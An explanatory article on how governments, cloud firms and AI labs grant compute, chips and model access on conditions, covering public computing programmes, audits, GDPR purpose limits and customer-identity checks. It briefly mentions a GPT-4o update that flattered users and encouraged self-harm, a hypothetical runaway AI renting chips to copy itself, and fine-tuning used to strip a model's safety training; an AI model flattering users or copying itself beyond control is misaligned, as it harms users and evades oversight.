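# Conditional, purpose-limited grants of compute and model access to AI developers, and how they are monitored

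## What a conditional grant of compute or model access is

A conditional grant of compute or model access lets a named party use AI chips, computing time or a trained AI model for a stated purpose and on stated terms. "Compute" is shorthand for processing power. A government makes such a grant when it gives a university group time on a national supercomputer or licenses the export of chips to a foreign buyer. A cloud company makes one when it rents out machines under a use policy, and an AI laboratory makes one when it opens a restricted model to customers it has vetted. The recipient may or may not pay. A chip sold at full price under an export licence still counts, because the buyer accepts limits on what happens to the chip afterwards.

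A conditional grant has seven parts. The grantor sets the terms and the recipient accepts them. The thing granted is hardware, machine time or the use of a model. A purpose limit restricts the recipient to certain kinds of work, and limits on quantity and time cap how much the recipient gets and for how long. Monitoring is whatever the grantor does to learn how the recipient is using the grant. The sanction is the penalty for a breach, most often an end to supply.

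OpenAI's early terms for GPT-3, a text-generating model from 2020, had nearly all of these. According to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), OpenAI approved users before letting them reach the model over the network. It sorted uses into those it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), those it disallowed (spam) and those it judged case by case (writing social media posts). A developer that provides access this way can cap the number of queries, monitor what users send and block those who break the rules. It can also change the rules later, which partly substitutes for an expiry date.

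### Training, running a model, and the units of compute

Most current AI models are large networks of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake to make the next answer slightly better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then use shorter rounds of training, called fine-tuning, to adapt the model to a task or teach it to refuse certain requests.

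Running the finished model is called "inference". The computer passes a user's input through the weights to produce an answer. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular model performs so many that inference takes most of the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload. It also estimates that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. This matters for grants because someone who obtains the weights can run the model without having to train it.

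The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.5 times 7.1. FLOP counts the total amount of work, while FLOPS or FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 used both, setting reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and for computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running continuously at 10²⁰ operations per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations.

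The number of FLOP in a job depends on how operations are counted. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, while computer vision papers count it as one, so totals for the same job can differ by nearly a factor of two. A cap written in FLOP therefore needs to state its counting rule. Cloud companies avoid the problem by billing in chip-hours, one chip reserved for one hour.

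### Four forms of grant, and the control each leaves

A grantor's ability to enforce conditions depends first on what it still holds after the handover. Grants take four basic forms, which the table lists in order of how much control the grantor keeps, from most to least.

| Form | What the recipient gets | What the grantor can still see | What the grantor can still switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
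| API access | A login to a model on the developer's machines | Who sends requests, how many, and what they contain | The account, a capability, or the whole model |
| Cloud computing time | The right to run its own programs on the provider's chips | The customer, the chip-hours, patterns of network traffic | The customer's machines |
| Chips | The hardware itself | The sale and the delivery; afterwards, what reports and inspections turn up | Future deliveries |
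| Copied weights | A file that anyone can duplicate | At most, who downloaded the first copy | The official download page |

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays with its developer. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what the host of a model can do, which is to monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. OpenAI used one of these powers in April 2025, when it returned GPT-4o to its previous version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The developer has less control if it also lets customers fine-tune the model through the API. Researchers have removed a closed model's safety training this way, although the provider can in principle detect such an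 attempt and stop it.

A recipient of cloud computing time runs its own programs, and the provider sees much less of what they do than it would with model access. But the provider keeps the chips, and Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever possesses a chip decides who can send it instructions and can unplug it from the network or the power supply. Cutting off a customer prevents it from running more jobs but doesn't affect a model it has already trained and downloaded.

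Selling a chip transfers possession, and with it the ability to exclude others, from the seller to the buyer. Unless the chip contains a lock or locator, the seller's strongest remaining leverage is the ability to withhold the next shipment. Still, because a chip is a single object, a buyer who passes it on no longer has it, and while one customer is using its capacity nobody else can.

Developers have even less control over copied weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPT-4o reversal with the case of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which had over 3 million downloads a month from one hosting site. No equivalent reversal was possible. A hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual users, but it cannot remove copies already stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer can also send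 weights to a few selected recipients, or tie the software to a licence key that expires. Shevlane judged such methods likely to be less secure than their cloud equivalents, and a developer using them cannot directly see how the recipient runs the model.

Arrangements often combine these forms in a chain. For example, a manufacturer sells chips to a cloud company, which rents computing time to a laboratory, which sells API access to a software firm, which serves the public. Each party deals mainly with the next one down, so a purpose limit set at the top reaches the bottom only if everyone in between writes it into their own terms and checks that it is followed.

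### Why compute can be counted

Interest in attaching conditions to compute owes much to a 2024 paper by Sastry and eighteen others from universities, policy institutes and OpenAI. They compared compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and gave four reasons why compute is easier to govern.

Compute is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs a building that can handle that load. It is excludable, for the reason already given about possession. It is quantifiable, since chips have published specifications and anyone with access can count them. A handful of firms make the chips and the equipment behind them. At the time of writing, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines on which the most advanced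 chips depend. High-end data-centre AI chips also made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute that took part in the work.

The other ingredients do badly on the same tests. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once someone publishes them; in the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. Skill is hard to measure, because proxies such as citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers, and governments are rightly limited in how far they may track or direct people. Sastry and colleagues rated a finished model low for both detectability and quantifiability, which is consistent with copied weights being at the bottom of the table above.

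A count of compute is a less certain guide to what the recipient can build. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that smaller models trained with fewer operations can also set the frontier of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says many projects now depend less on large central clusters because of training methods that copy a stronger model's outputs ("distillation") and techniques that spread the work over several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes existing policy for assuming, without demonstrating, that hardware controls are technically feasible. These points don't contradict the narrower claim that a grantor can measure how much compute it has handed over.

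### Why purpose is harder to observe

A grantor can check identity, quantity and location against something other than the recipient's own account, such as a company register, a billing meter or a building. Purpose has no such outside record. It concerns what the recipient intends and then does over the following months, and it can change the day after the grantor approves it.

In a data centre, it is hard to tell what compute is being used for, partly for technical reasons. Chips receive a stream of very low-level instructions, and nothing in the stream labels the work as cancer research or weapons design. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), on the part that cloud companies could play in regulation, therefore treats identity verification, compute accounting and the classification of workloads as separate tasks. Sastry and colleagues note that a small enough volume of compute rules out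 certain kinds of system, and that clusters serving customers need constant internet traffic, whereas training clusters typically read data stored on site. Such signals may distinguish training from inference, but they don't show what the model is for. Inspecting workloads more closely risks violating the customer's privacy and exposing trade secrets.

An API provider is better placed because it can read the requests, but the same request can serve opposite purposes. Casper and colleagues mention offensive hacking and defensive security as closely intertwined capabilities, and a question about a software flaw may come from someone who wants to repair it or exploit it.

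Shevlane thought a grantor could not hand over only the harmless part of know-how or software that the recipient holds, because users who know enough for the good uses also know enough for the bad ones. His example was DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot that its makers thought often produced offensive outputs. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully.

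Grantors therefore tend to check a declared purpose against things they can measure. Toh and Jain propose such a check in a scheme that sorts AI systems into three tiers of access. A regulator compares the developer's stated purpose for a system with the system's capability and autonomy. The stated purpose can move a system only into a more restricted tier, so calling a powerful model "educational" doesn't loosen its restrictions. The scheme is untried, and it classifies systems rather than individual users, but the rule is sensible for any grant in which recipients describe their own work.

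### Why grant on terms at all

Conditions let a grantor start with a limited group and then widen, narrow or end the grant as it learns, provided the form of the grant leaves it something to withdraw. Refusing a grant gives up its benefits and often revenue. An unconditional grant is hard to correct, which matters because developers are poor at forecasting how people will use a new technology.

The motives for these grants vary. Public computing programmes such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States aim to narrow the gap between technology companies and academic researchers who cannot afford large amounts of compute. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was giving vetted security specialists a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails so they could hunt for bugs and study malware. A chip export licence lets a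 government approve one sale to one buyer while holding back others. The United States, for example, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022.

When the aim is to support good work, many economists would give cash instead of compute and let recipients decide what they need. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this debate without settling it. Unlike cash, a compute grant can be used only for computing, and the grantor can see how much the recipient has used.

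A more serious complaint is that whoever sets the terms has the power to decide who gets to compete. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted Mythos Preview model. Shevlane accepted that structured access, his term for controlled use at arm's length, gives the developer power. But he replied that giving the software away does not share out that power either, because users can then use the system as they like but have no say over how others use it. He proposed that governments or independent bodies set rules for the developer's decisions.

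## Turning a purpose into conditions that can be checked

A grantor turns a purpose such as medical research into conditions it can check against records. It approves named people and a written description of one project. It allots a fixed number of chip-hours between a start and an end date, sets rules for data and software, and asks for a report and a publication. Meeting these conditions is only weak evidence that the grant serves its purpose. A cancer researcher with an approved project and a valid account could still use some of the chip-hours to train a model to trade shares.

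Public computing programmes are useful examples of how this works because they publish much of their paperwork. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a pilot that matches researchers with machines, models and data from partner organisations. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers time on supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys and shares supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, gives access to "AI Factories", centres built around machines suited to AI. All three programmes provide computing time free to recipients.

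### Before the grant: eligibility, review and the written project

NAIRR applicants can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time of year. According to a presentation by the NAIRR Pilot, two or more reviewers read each proposal in a roughly monthly round, and a committee with a member from every organisation that supplies resources then matches the chosen projects to machines. In its 2024 call, the NAIRR Pilot told reviewers to assess the fit with the call's theme, the likelihood of near-term progress, the feasibility of the method, the need for advanced computing and the team's experience with it. It expected projects to finish within six months. Researchers who only want to test their code can apply for a start-up grant of up to three months, with a review of about two weeks, according to *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), a guide from UCR Research Computing at the University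 of California, Riverside.

Under the NAIRR Pilot's eligibility guidance (2025), the work must have an AI component and everyone on the project must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Citizenship matters only if the supplier of a particular machine makes it a condition. Applicants must also use an institutional email address, which is a simple way to have a university vouch for its own staff.

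The UK process requires more of applicants. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed to applicants in July, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI in Bristol. Applicants filled in an online form naming everyone who would use the machine, then uploaded answers for reviewers to score. After UKRI staff checked eligibility, the applicants did the expert review themselves, each reading up to five other proposals. Anyone who missed the review deadline forfeited their own application. UKRI separated the reviewer pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a competitor.

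The call had four criteria:

- fit with a priority area, such as medical research or fusion energy, and credible expected results
- ambition, or an opportunity that would not exist without the machine
- earlier use of AI chips, with evidence that the work now depends on having more of them
- ethical considerations and a plan for managing them

Each proposal fell into one of three tiers based on its reviewers' scores. UKRI gave priority to the top tier and drew lots when it had to choose between proposals of similar standing. Staff from UKRI and the government department for science made the final decision. Other UK calls work differently. For example, the UK government's *AIRR compute opportunity* for AI in science used an independent panel.

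EuroHPC JU splits its AI access by type of user. Under its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), scientists, public bodies and companies in EU-funded research projects can apply for six months of computing time. The host of the machine reviews each proposal technically, and experts judge its excellence, its innovation and impact, and the quality of its plan. Projects that pass get time on a first come, first served basis. An earlier AI scheme used the same three criteria. Two independent experts scored each criterion from 0 to 5, and a proposal needed at least 3 on each and 10 in total, so scoring the minimum on all three was not enough (EuroHPC JU, 2024).

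Other companies use one of three industrial routes described in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. The table compares these with the three main UK routes.

| Route | Chip-hours | Longest duration | Check before access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Light review by staff, within two months |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | Light review by staff, within two weeks |
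| UK open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 12 months | Scored review by fellow applicants, with some drawing of lots |
| EU Playground | Small, on one system | 3 months | Eligibility and technical check, within two working days |
| EU Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 | 3 months | First come, first served, approval within four working days |
| EU Large Scale | More than 50,000 | 1 year | Evaluation after a cut-off date |

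Scrutiny grows with the number of chip-hours. This makes sense if the main worry is wasting a scarce machine, but less so if it is misuse, because a small project can be more dangerous than a large one. For the Gateway route, UKRI (2025) has reviewers ask whether the project is in scope, whether the machine would add value and whether anyone has raised concerns about the compliance information. Only the last question could identify an applicant with bad intentions. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) has no competitive selection.

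Sometimes a grantor relies on another organization's evaluation. According to slides by the EuroHPC JU (2025), companies with certain awards from the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for start-ups, skip further evaluation and go to the front of the queue. The Council's judges, however, chose those companies as promising businesses, not as users of a particular machine.

In the UK, a business also has to classify its purpose, because subsidy law limits how much of a project's cost the free compute can cover, and the limit depends on the type of work. For a small firm on the Gateway route, the limit is 70% for "industrial research" but 45% for "experimental development", which is closer to a finished product. If the compute is worth £450,000, the firm must itself spend about £193,000 on a research project, or £550,000 on a development project. Firms therefore have a reason to describe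 their work as research, and the reviewer relies mostly on the firm's own description.

### During the grant: hours, people and permitted work

The amount of compute used is the easiest condition to check while a project is running, because the machine's scheduling software can count chip-hours without inspecting what the user runs. Under the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an idle chip in a reservation counts the same as a busy one.

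UKRI sets quotas over the life of an open access project so that one team cannot crowd out the others. Recipients on the Rapid Access route must use their hours within three months. Under UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, they can ask once for 50% more if they have used over 90% of the original amount. A team can meet the 90% threshold without using its hours well, since one that finished early might run unnecessary jobs to qualify.

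The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI come closest to a true purpose limit. They allow people to use the system only for the research project for which they received access, "in accordance with the description you have previously provided". The *Acceptable Use Policy* of ACCESS, a US programme that shares research computers among universities, similarly limits users to work consistent with the goals in their allocation request. Because both rules make the applicant's own text the standard, a vague description is hard to breach. A reviewer who insists on a precise description makes the later check possible.

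Rules about who may use an account support the rule about the project. Isambard users may not share accounts, and a project leader may create sub-accounts only for employees of the institutions named on the research grant. The leader is responsible for all use of those sub-accounts. In the American programme, ACCESS requires the project leader to vet each new member and attest that the account belongs to the right person.

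The Isambard terms also cover data and software. Users may send and receive data only at locations listed in their due-diligence assessment and approved by the university or UKRI. They may not process material above OFFICIAL, the lowest level of UK government classification. They may use university-supplied software only for their research project. But they can install other packages if the licences don't conflict with the terms, so the university has no fixed list of programs from which to infer a project's purpose. Confining a protein project to approved programs would be easier to police, but awkward for researchers who write their own code.

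Some conditions are hard to reconcile with the grants they govern. The Isambard terms forbid "any commercial use" and research for commercial gain. Yet UKRI offers the same machine to small businesses for "early-stage development" of AI products before launch and hopes that they will "respond rapidly to market opportunities". UKRI may regard everything before launch as research, or the offer letters may contain terms that resolve the conflict. But a firm that read only the public documents could reasonably be unsure whether its project was allowed.

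Programmes also differ on defence. Applicants to the 2024 EuroHPC scheme promised not to use the results for military purposes, while the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* listed defence and national security among its priority areas. A team in a country eligible for both could do the same study under either, as long as it never used the EuroHPC results for military purposes.

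The University of Bristol finds out what users are doing mainly by asking them. Users must provide information about their data, software and results when the university reasonably requests it to verify compliance. An operator can also monitor jobs directly, to the extent that the work is visible from outside. In *Future of compute review*, an earlier submission to the UK's review of its computing strategy, a group of AI governance specialists went further. They recommended more compute for academics and monitoring of compute use, with different tiers of oversight for different amounts.

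### After the grant: reports and publication

On Vega, a supercomputer in Slovenia, IZUM's *EuroHPC Access* gives users at most one month after a EuroHPC project ends to move their data out, and they cannot run jobs during that month. The project leader must also send EuroHPC JU a final report within three months, with the results and comments on how the resources worked out. The 2024 scheme required the leader's employment contract to last at least three months beyond the end of the allocation, so that the leader would still be in post to write the report.

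Publication lets outsiders check how an award was used. EuroHPC JU could publish the final reports from the 2024 scheme, with team members' names and affiliations, one year after the allocation ended. Authors also had to include a set acknowledgement with a project number in every paper that drew on the machine, so readers can match a paper to an award and see whether the topic fits. The general rules for AI Factories are looser, but under EuroHPC JU's current guidance users still commit to an acknowledgement, a final report and help with publicity events.

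At the start of a project, NAIRR lists its leader, institution, title, summary and allocated resources on its website, so a colleague who notices that the work has drifted can compare it with the summary. ACCESS awards its allocations for open research intended for publication. The Isambard terms require users to make all results freely available, so secret work is a breach even if its subject was approved.

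A final report, written by the recipient, shows that some of the promised work took place but not where all the hours went. A team could truthfully report protein results that took only half of its allocation, without saying how it used the rest. A lack of results doesn't prove misuse either, since experiments fail. Reviewers could learn more by comparing the report with the usage records and asking, for instance, why a team used 400,000 chip-hours on a model that normally takes 50,000. The NAIRR Pilot's *Management and Governance* makes one working group responsible for both the review procedures and the reporting of resource usage, so that group has both kinds of record.

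### Audit rights, sanctions and findings of misuse

The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, which reproduces part of the grant agreement for Isambard-AI, allows UKRI to inspect the university's financial and other records, appoint someone else to do so, and demand a statement from an independent auditor. UKRI may also ask for an end-of-award report within three months and information about outcomes for up to seven years.

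These rights mostly concern the money for building and running the machine. The agreement defines the university's "Project" as buying, maintaining and managing Isambard-AI, and excludes the research that individual users do there. An auditor could therefore confirm that the university spent the grant properly without learning whether a user who claimed to be building a protein model was actually building one. To check that, the university relies on its own right to request information from users. Users must also avoid doing anything that would put the university in breach of its agreement with UKRI.

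The university's sanctions over users are considerable:

- It may suspend access if it or UKRI thinks that a user is breaking the terms, and then discuss the matter with the project leader.
- It may stop a running program or slow a data transfer where that is necessary to protect the system, other users or its own legitimate interests.
- It may close accounts after a material breach or if the use poses a security risk.
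- It may sue for its losses, including damage to its reputation.

The university limits its liability to £1,000 in most cases. UKRI can pause any open access project to make room for urgent national work, so a pause isn't by itself a sign of wrongdoing.

Under EuroHPC JU's published rules, a missing final report may disqualify later proposals from any member of the research group, which gives colleagues a reason to chase the person who owes it. This penalty would matter to a university team that applies every year, but hardly at all to a start-up that needed one large training run and already has its model. In the United States, ACCESS, the project leader and the supplier of the machine can each suspend or terminate access. NAIRR draws on many suppliers, so its users may also have to follow rules specific to the machine they use.

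Findings of misuse are less visible than awards. The University of Bristol must tell UKRI within a month if it opens a formal misconduct investigation connected with the machine, and must later report the outcome. The agreement doesn't oblige either body to publish the findings. UKRI is subject to the UK's Freedom of Information Act, so a member of the public could ask how many users it knows to have lost access, although exemptions might block the details. EuroHPC JU's governing board approved an anti-fraud strategy for 2026 to 2028 in June 2026, according to its *Documents* list. Without regular figures on checks and breaches, outsiders cannot tell whether a programme has few breaches or rarely looks for them.

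### A worked example: 500,000 chip-hours for protein research

Suppose a university group asks for 500,000 H100-class chip-hours to train a model that predicts how mutations change the shape of proteins linked to heart disease. This amount is well within the range of the UK open access call. It equals 57 chips running continuously for a year, or all 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI running for nearly four days.

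The grantor can set many specific conditions. It knows the project's leader and members, the source of the protein data, the end date and the number of hours. It can refuse to provide more than 57 chips. At the end it can ask for the model, a paper and an explanation of any unused time.

Now convert the hours into operations. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real programs reach only part of that speed because chips wait for data and for each other, so assume 35%. One chip-hour then gives:

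3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ operations

Multiplying by 500,000 gives about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The utilisation figure is a guess, but the result isn't very sensitive to it. Utilisation of 20% would give 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and 50% would give 9 × 10²³.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Under an indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. At 35% utilisation, the protein grant provides about six times that much compute, so the group would pass 10²³ FLOP after some 79,000 chip-hours, or 16% of the allocation. It could use the other 84% on proteins, publish a good paper and still have trained a language model at the EU's threshold.

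The meter would show 500,000 chip-hours whichever purpose the developer used them for. The Commission's test reflects this problem, since it combines an amount of compute with a question about what the model can do. A protein model trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP would fall outside the test because it doesn't generate language or pictures.

A cap on chip-hours rules out training the very largest models from scratch. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 8 million chip-hours on the same assumptions. That equals the budget of the entire UK open access call, and the largest single grant, 1.4 million chip-hours, would provide less than a fifth of it. But the cap does not distinguish between the many kinds of model that fit under it, and lowering it to 79,000 hours would also stop legitimate protein projects.

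Caps also apply to each award separately, and a recipient may hold more than one. UKRI does not limit how many applications one organisation can make on its Rapid Access route. Four grants of 20,000 chip-hours total 80,000, enough to pass 10²³ FLOP if a firm carried a partly trained model from one project to the next. Reviewers might well notice four similar requests from the same firm, but they would have to compare the applications instead of judging each alone. Even a perfect count of compute used on the granted machine does not cover the recipient's own chips, which the grant may free for other work.

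The wording of the project matters as well as the size. A grant for "protein research" would cover heart disease, new enzymes and the study of toxins. If the grant were instead for "effects of mutations on proteins linked to inherited heart disease", a toxin project would be an obvious breach. But pursuing a good idea that the group had in month four might also be a breach, unless the terms let the group ask for a change.

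### Purpose limitation in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, has the most developed legal version of a purpose limit. Under Article 5, an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. It must also be able to show that it complies. Regulators can therefore ask for its records and treat missing records as a failure, without having to prove a secret purpose. Fines for breaking the basic principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

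Unlike the Isambard terms, the GDPR also has a test for changes of purpose. Under Article 6, an organisation that wants to reuse data for a new purpose without fresh consent or a specific law must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. A computing programme could use a similar test, for example by letting the heart-disease group move to a related protein after a short written note but requiring a new review if it wanted to work on toxins.

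People still disagree about how specific the original purpose must be. In a 2013 opinion on the GDPR's predecessor, the EU's data protection authorities considered phrases such as "marketing purposes" or "future research" usually too vague without more detail. A strict reading protects people by letting them know in advance what will happen to their data. Researchers reply that they often cannot know in advance which questions the data will help answer. The GDPR partly allows for this. Its preamble lets people consent to whole areas of scientific research, and Article 5 treats later scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if there are proper safeguards.

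Machine learning makes the dispute harder. Funta and Kohlenz, in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, observe that companies rarely collect sales data, such as purchase histories, to train models, but want to reuse data they already have. PANELFIT's *Purpose limitation*, guidance from an EU-funded project, advises developers to fix the purpose at the start of training. That's easier for a model that flags card fraud than for a general-purpose model, whose selling point is that customers will find uses for it. The European Commission has proposed a new GDPR article to clarify that companies may in principle rely on a "legitimate interest" to develop and run AI. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a legal commentary on the proposal, predicts little practical relief, because companies would still have to assess each case, including its purpose.

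Even in this well-developed law, conditions that leave a record are easier to enforce. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, had copied customer data into a test database. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may make such a copy if testing is compatible with the original purpose, but may not keep it longer than the tests need. Judging compatibility takes a legal argument about customers' expectations, while an old copy that the company forgot to delete can be found by checking the dates.

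The GDPR protects personal data, but a trained model or an anonymised dataset may fall outside it. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) call this a regulatory gap in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*. In their example, patients agree to let researchers use their medical data for clinical studies, and somebody trains a model on the data. An insurer later uses the model to score applicants' risk, or an employer uses it to screen job candidates, although the patients did not agree to either use.

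Their remedy is a purpose limit on the model itself. A developer would state the model's purposes in advance, and those purposes would have to be compatible with the ones for which it gathered the training data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) extend the duty over the model's whole life in a German version of the argument, *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle*. They don't think the AI Act already imposes such a limit. Mühlhoff explains in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* that the Act applies when a company puts a model on the market, and that it doesn't treat secondary use as a risk factor. He suggests that the Act's database of high-risk systems could be a starting point for supervision.

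The proposal would fill a gap, but a public database entry records only a declared purpose. A supervisor would still need a way to see what the model's later users do with it, and that depends on who holds the weights. A hospital that kept the model on its own servers could refuse the insurer access. The university group on Isambard-AI would have more difficulty if it had trained its heart-disease model on patient data, because its grant terms require it to make all results freely available and to make every reasonable effort to see that they serve the aims stated for the machine. If the model counts as a result, publishing the weights would meet the first requirement but leave the group with almost no way to meet the second.

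## Checking who the recipient is

A grant's conditions bind a named party, so the grantor must first confirm that the party exists and is who it claims to be. Public computing programmes mostly leave this to universities, which vouch for their own staff. A cloud company that sells to anyone with a payment card has nobody to vouch for its customers. Policy researchers have therefore borrowed the know-your-customer (KYC) check from banking. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), it began as a tool against money laundering and terrorist financing.

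### The steps of a check

Suppose a start-up asks a cloud company for computing time. The company first checks who is opening the account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed US rule, would require cloud companies to collect at least the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers, and the IP addresses used to access the account. These are easy to collect because customers type in most of them. To verify them, the company needs a document, such as a passport, or a record that the customer doesn't control, such as a bank's.

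The cloud company can then check the start-up itself by looking up its registration number, legal address and directors in a company register, and confirming that the person opening the account has authority to act for it. A register entry shows only that the firm legally exists. In many countries anyone can set up a company within days for a small fee.

The cloud company then looks for the firm's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, even through other companies. The Bureau defines a beneficial owner as an individual who holds at least 25% of the ownership interests or exercises "substantial control". If five investors each hold 20%, nobody meets the 25% test, and the cloud company has to work out who exercises substantial control. The Bureau asked for comments on what that term should mean.

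All the names collected so far are checked against restricted lists. An important one for chips is the US government's Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. The check depends on the earlier ownership research, because a listed firm can register a new company whose name is on no list. It also produces false alarms when an innocent customer shares a name with a listed organisation.

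The start-up also states what it wants the chips for, and the cloud company can check whether this fits the rest of the file. Enzyme design is plausible for a firm with biologists on its staff, but less so for one that registered last month as a furniture importer. This check catches clumsy lies but can miss careful ones, so chip export licensing authorities and programmes that give security specialists stronger models ask for further evidence of intended use.

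A check can go out of date when a firm changes owners. The Bureau wanted every new beneficial owner to go through the same identification as the person who opened the account. It also asked whether providers should request the information again when a foreign person returns to an account idle for more than two years.

The Bureau would have required each provider to decide in advance how to handle customers it could not verify, including when to refuse an account, when to allow access under closer monitoring while it kept trying to verify the customer, and when to close the account. Providers would also have needed a remedy for legitimate customers who failed verification, and for people whose details somebody else had used to open a fraudulent account.

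### Egan and Heim's proposal for compute providers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that supply AI compute to check who their customers are. At the time, US export controls restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese organisation could rent the same chips remotely. US cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities before giving them access.

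Egan and Heim argued that renting out compute is easier to control than selling chips, since a cloud company can still cut a customer off, while a buyer of chips can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, because they thought American companies would lose market share while China built up its own supply.

Their scheme applies the check only to customers buying very large amounts of compute. They wanted the government to set the threshold in total operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they bill, and to revise it with industry as training became more efficient. If the government chose the 10²⁶ operations of the October 2023 executive order, the threshold would be roughly 79 million chip-hours at the rate assumed earlier for the protein project, far more than any university group or ordinary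 start-up would buy.

Above the compute threshold, providers would gather information on customers, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and could forbid providers from selling above-threshold compute to companies on the Entity List. Egan and Heim also thought that if every large customer had to be a genuine legal entity, a runaway AI program that tried to rent chips to copy itself would have trouble opening an account.

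As with caps on separate awards, a customer could get round the threshold by splitting the work, here among several providers. Egan and Heim wanted providers to cooperate to prevent this, and asked the government for guidance on how providers could share information without breaking antitrust law, since competitors that exchange customer data can look like a cartel.

Their claim that controls on cloud access need no privacy trade-off is weaker. They reasoned that providers already know how much compute each customer uses, which is true. But identity documents and ownership records are often new information, and the scheme would pass some of it to the government.

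The United States has not put customer checks for large cloud providers into law. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still described them as a proposal.

### The US cloud-customer rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published its own plan in January 2024. The plan relied on two executive orders, a January 2021 order about foreign hackers and the October 2023 order on AI. The hackers would rent American servers, launch an attack, and move to new servers before investigators could trace them.

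Because of this origin, the identity checks proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, unlike Egan and Heim's, have no compute threshold. They would apply to any service that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software, including free trials. The checks would cover a hobbyist abroad with one small server but not an American company training a very large model.

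Providers would collect the basic facts from every customer but verify only foreign customers. However, a provider has to know who is foreign before it knows whom to verify, and a hacker can claim to be American. The Bureau was aware of this problem and asked whether the facts on its list would let providers distinguish foreign customers from American ones. It decided against collecting national identification numbers, which it considered unnecessary and too burdensome.

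Other duties concerned records and resellers:

- Providers would keep identity records for two years after a customer last used or closed the account.
- Once a year they would certify their programme to the department and report how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.
- Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would need an equivalent programme, and a provider with evidence that a reseller was neglecting it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.
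- Providers would report any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, naming the customer and disclosing that the training run existed.

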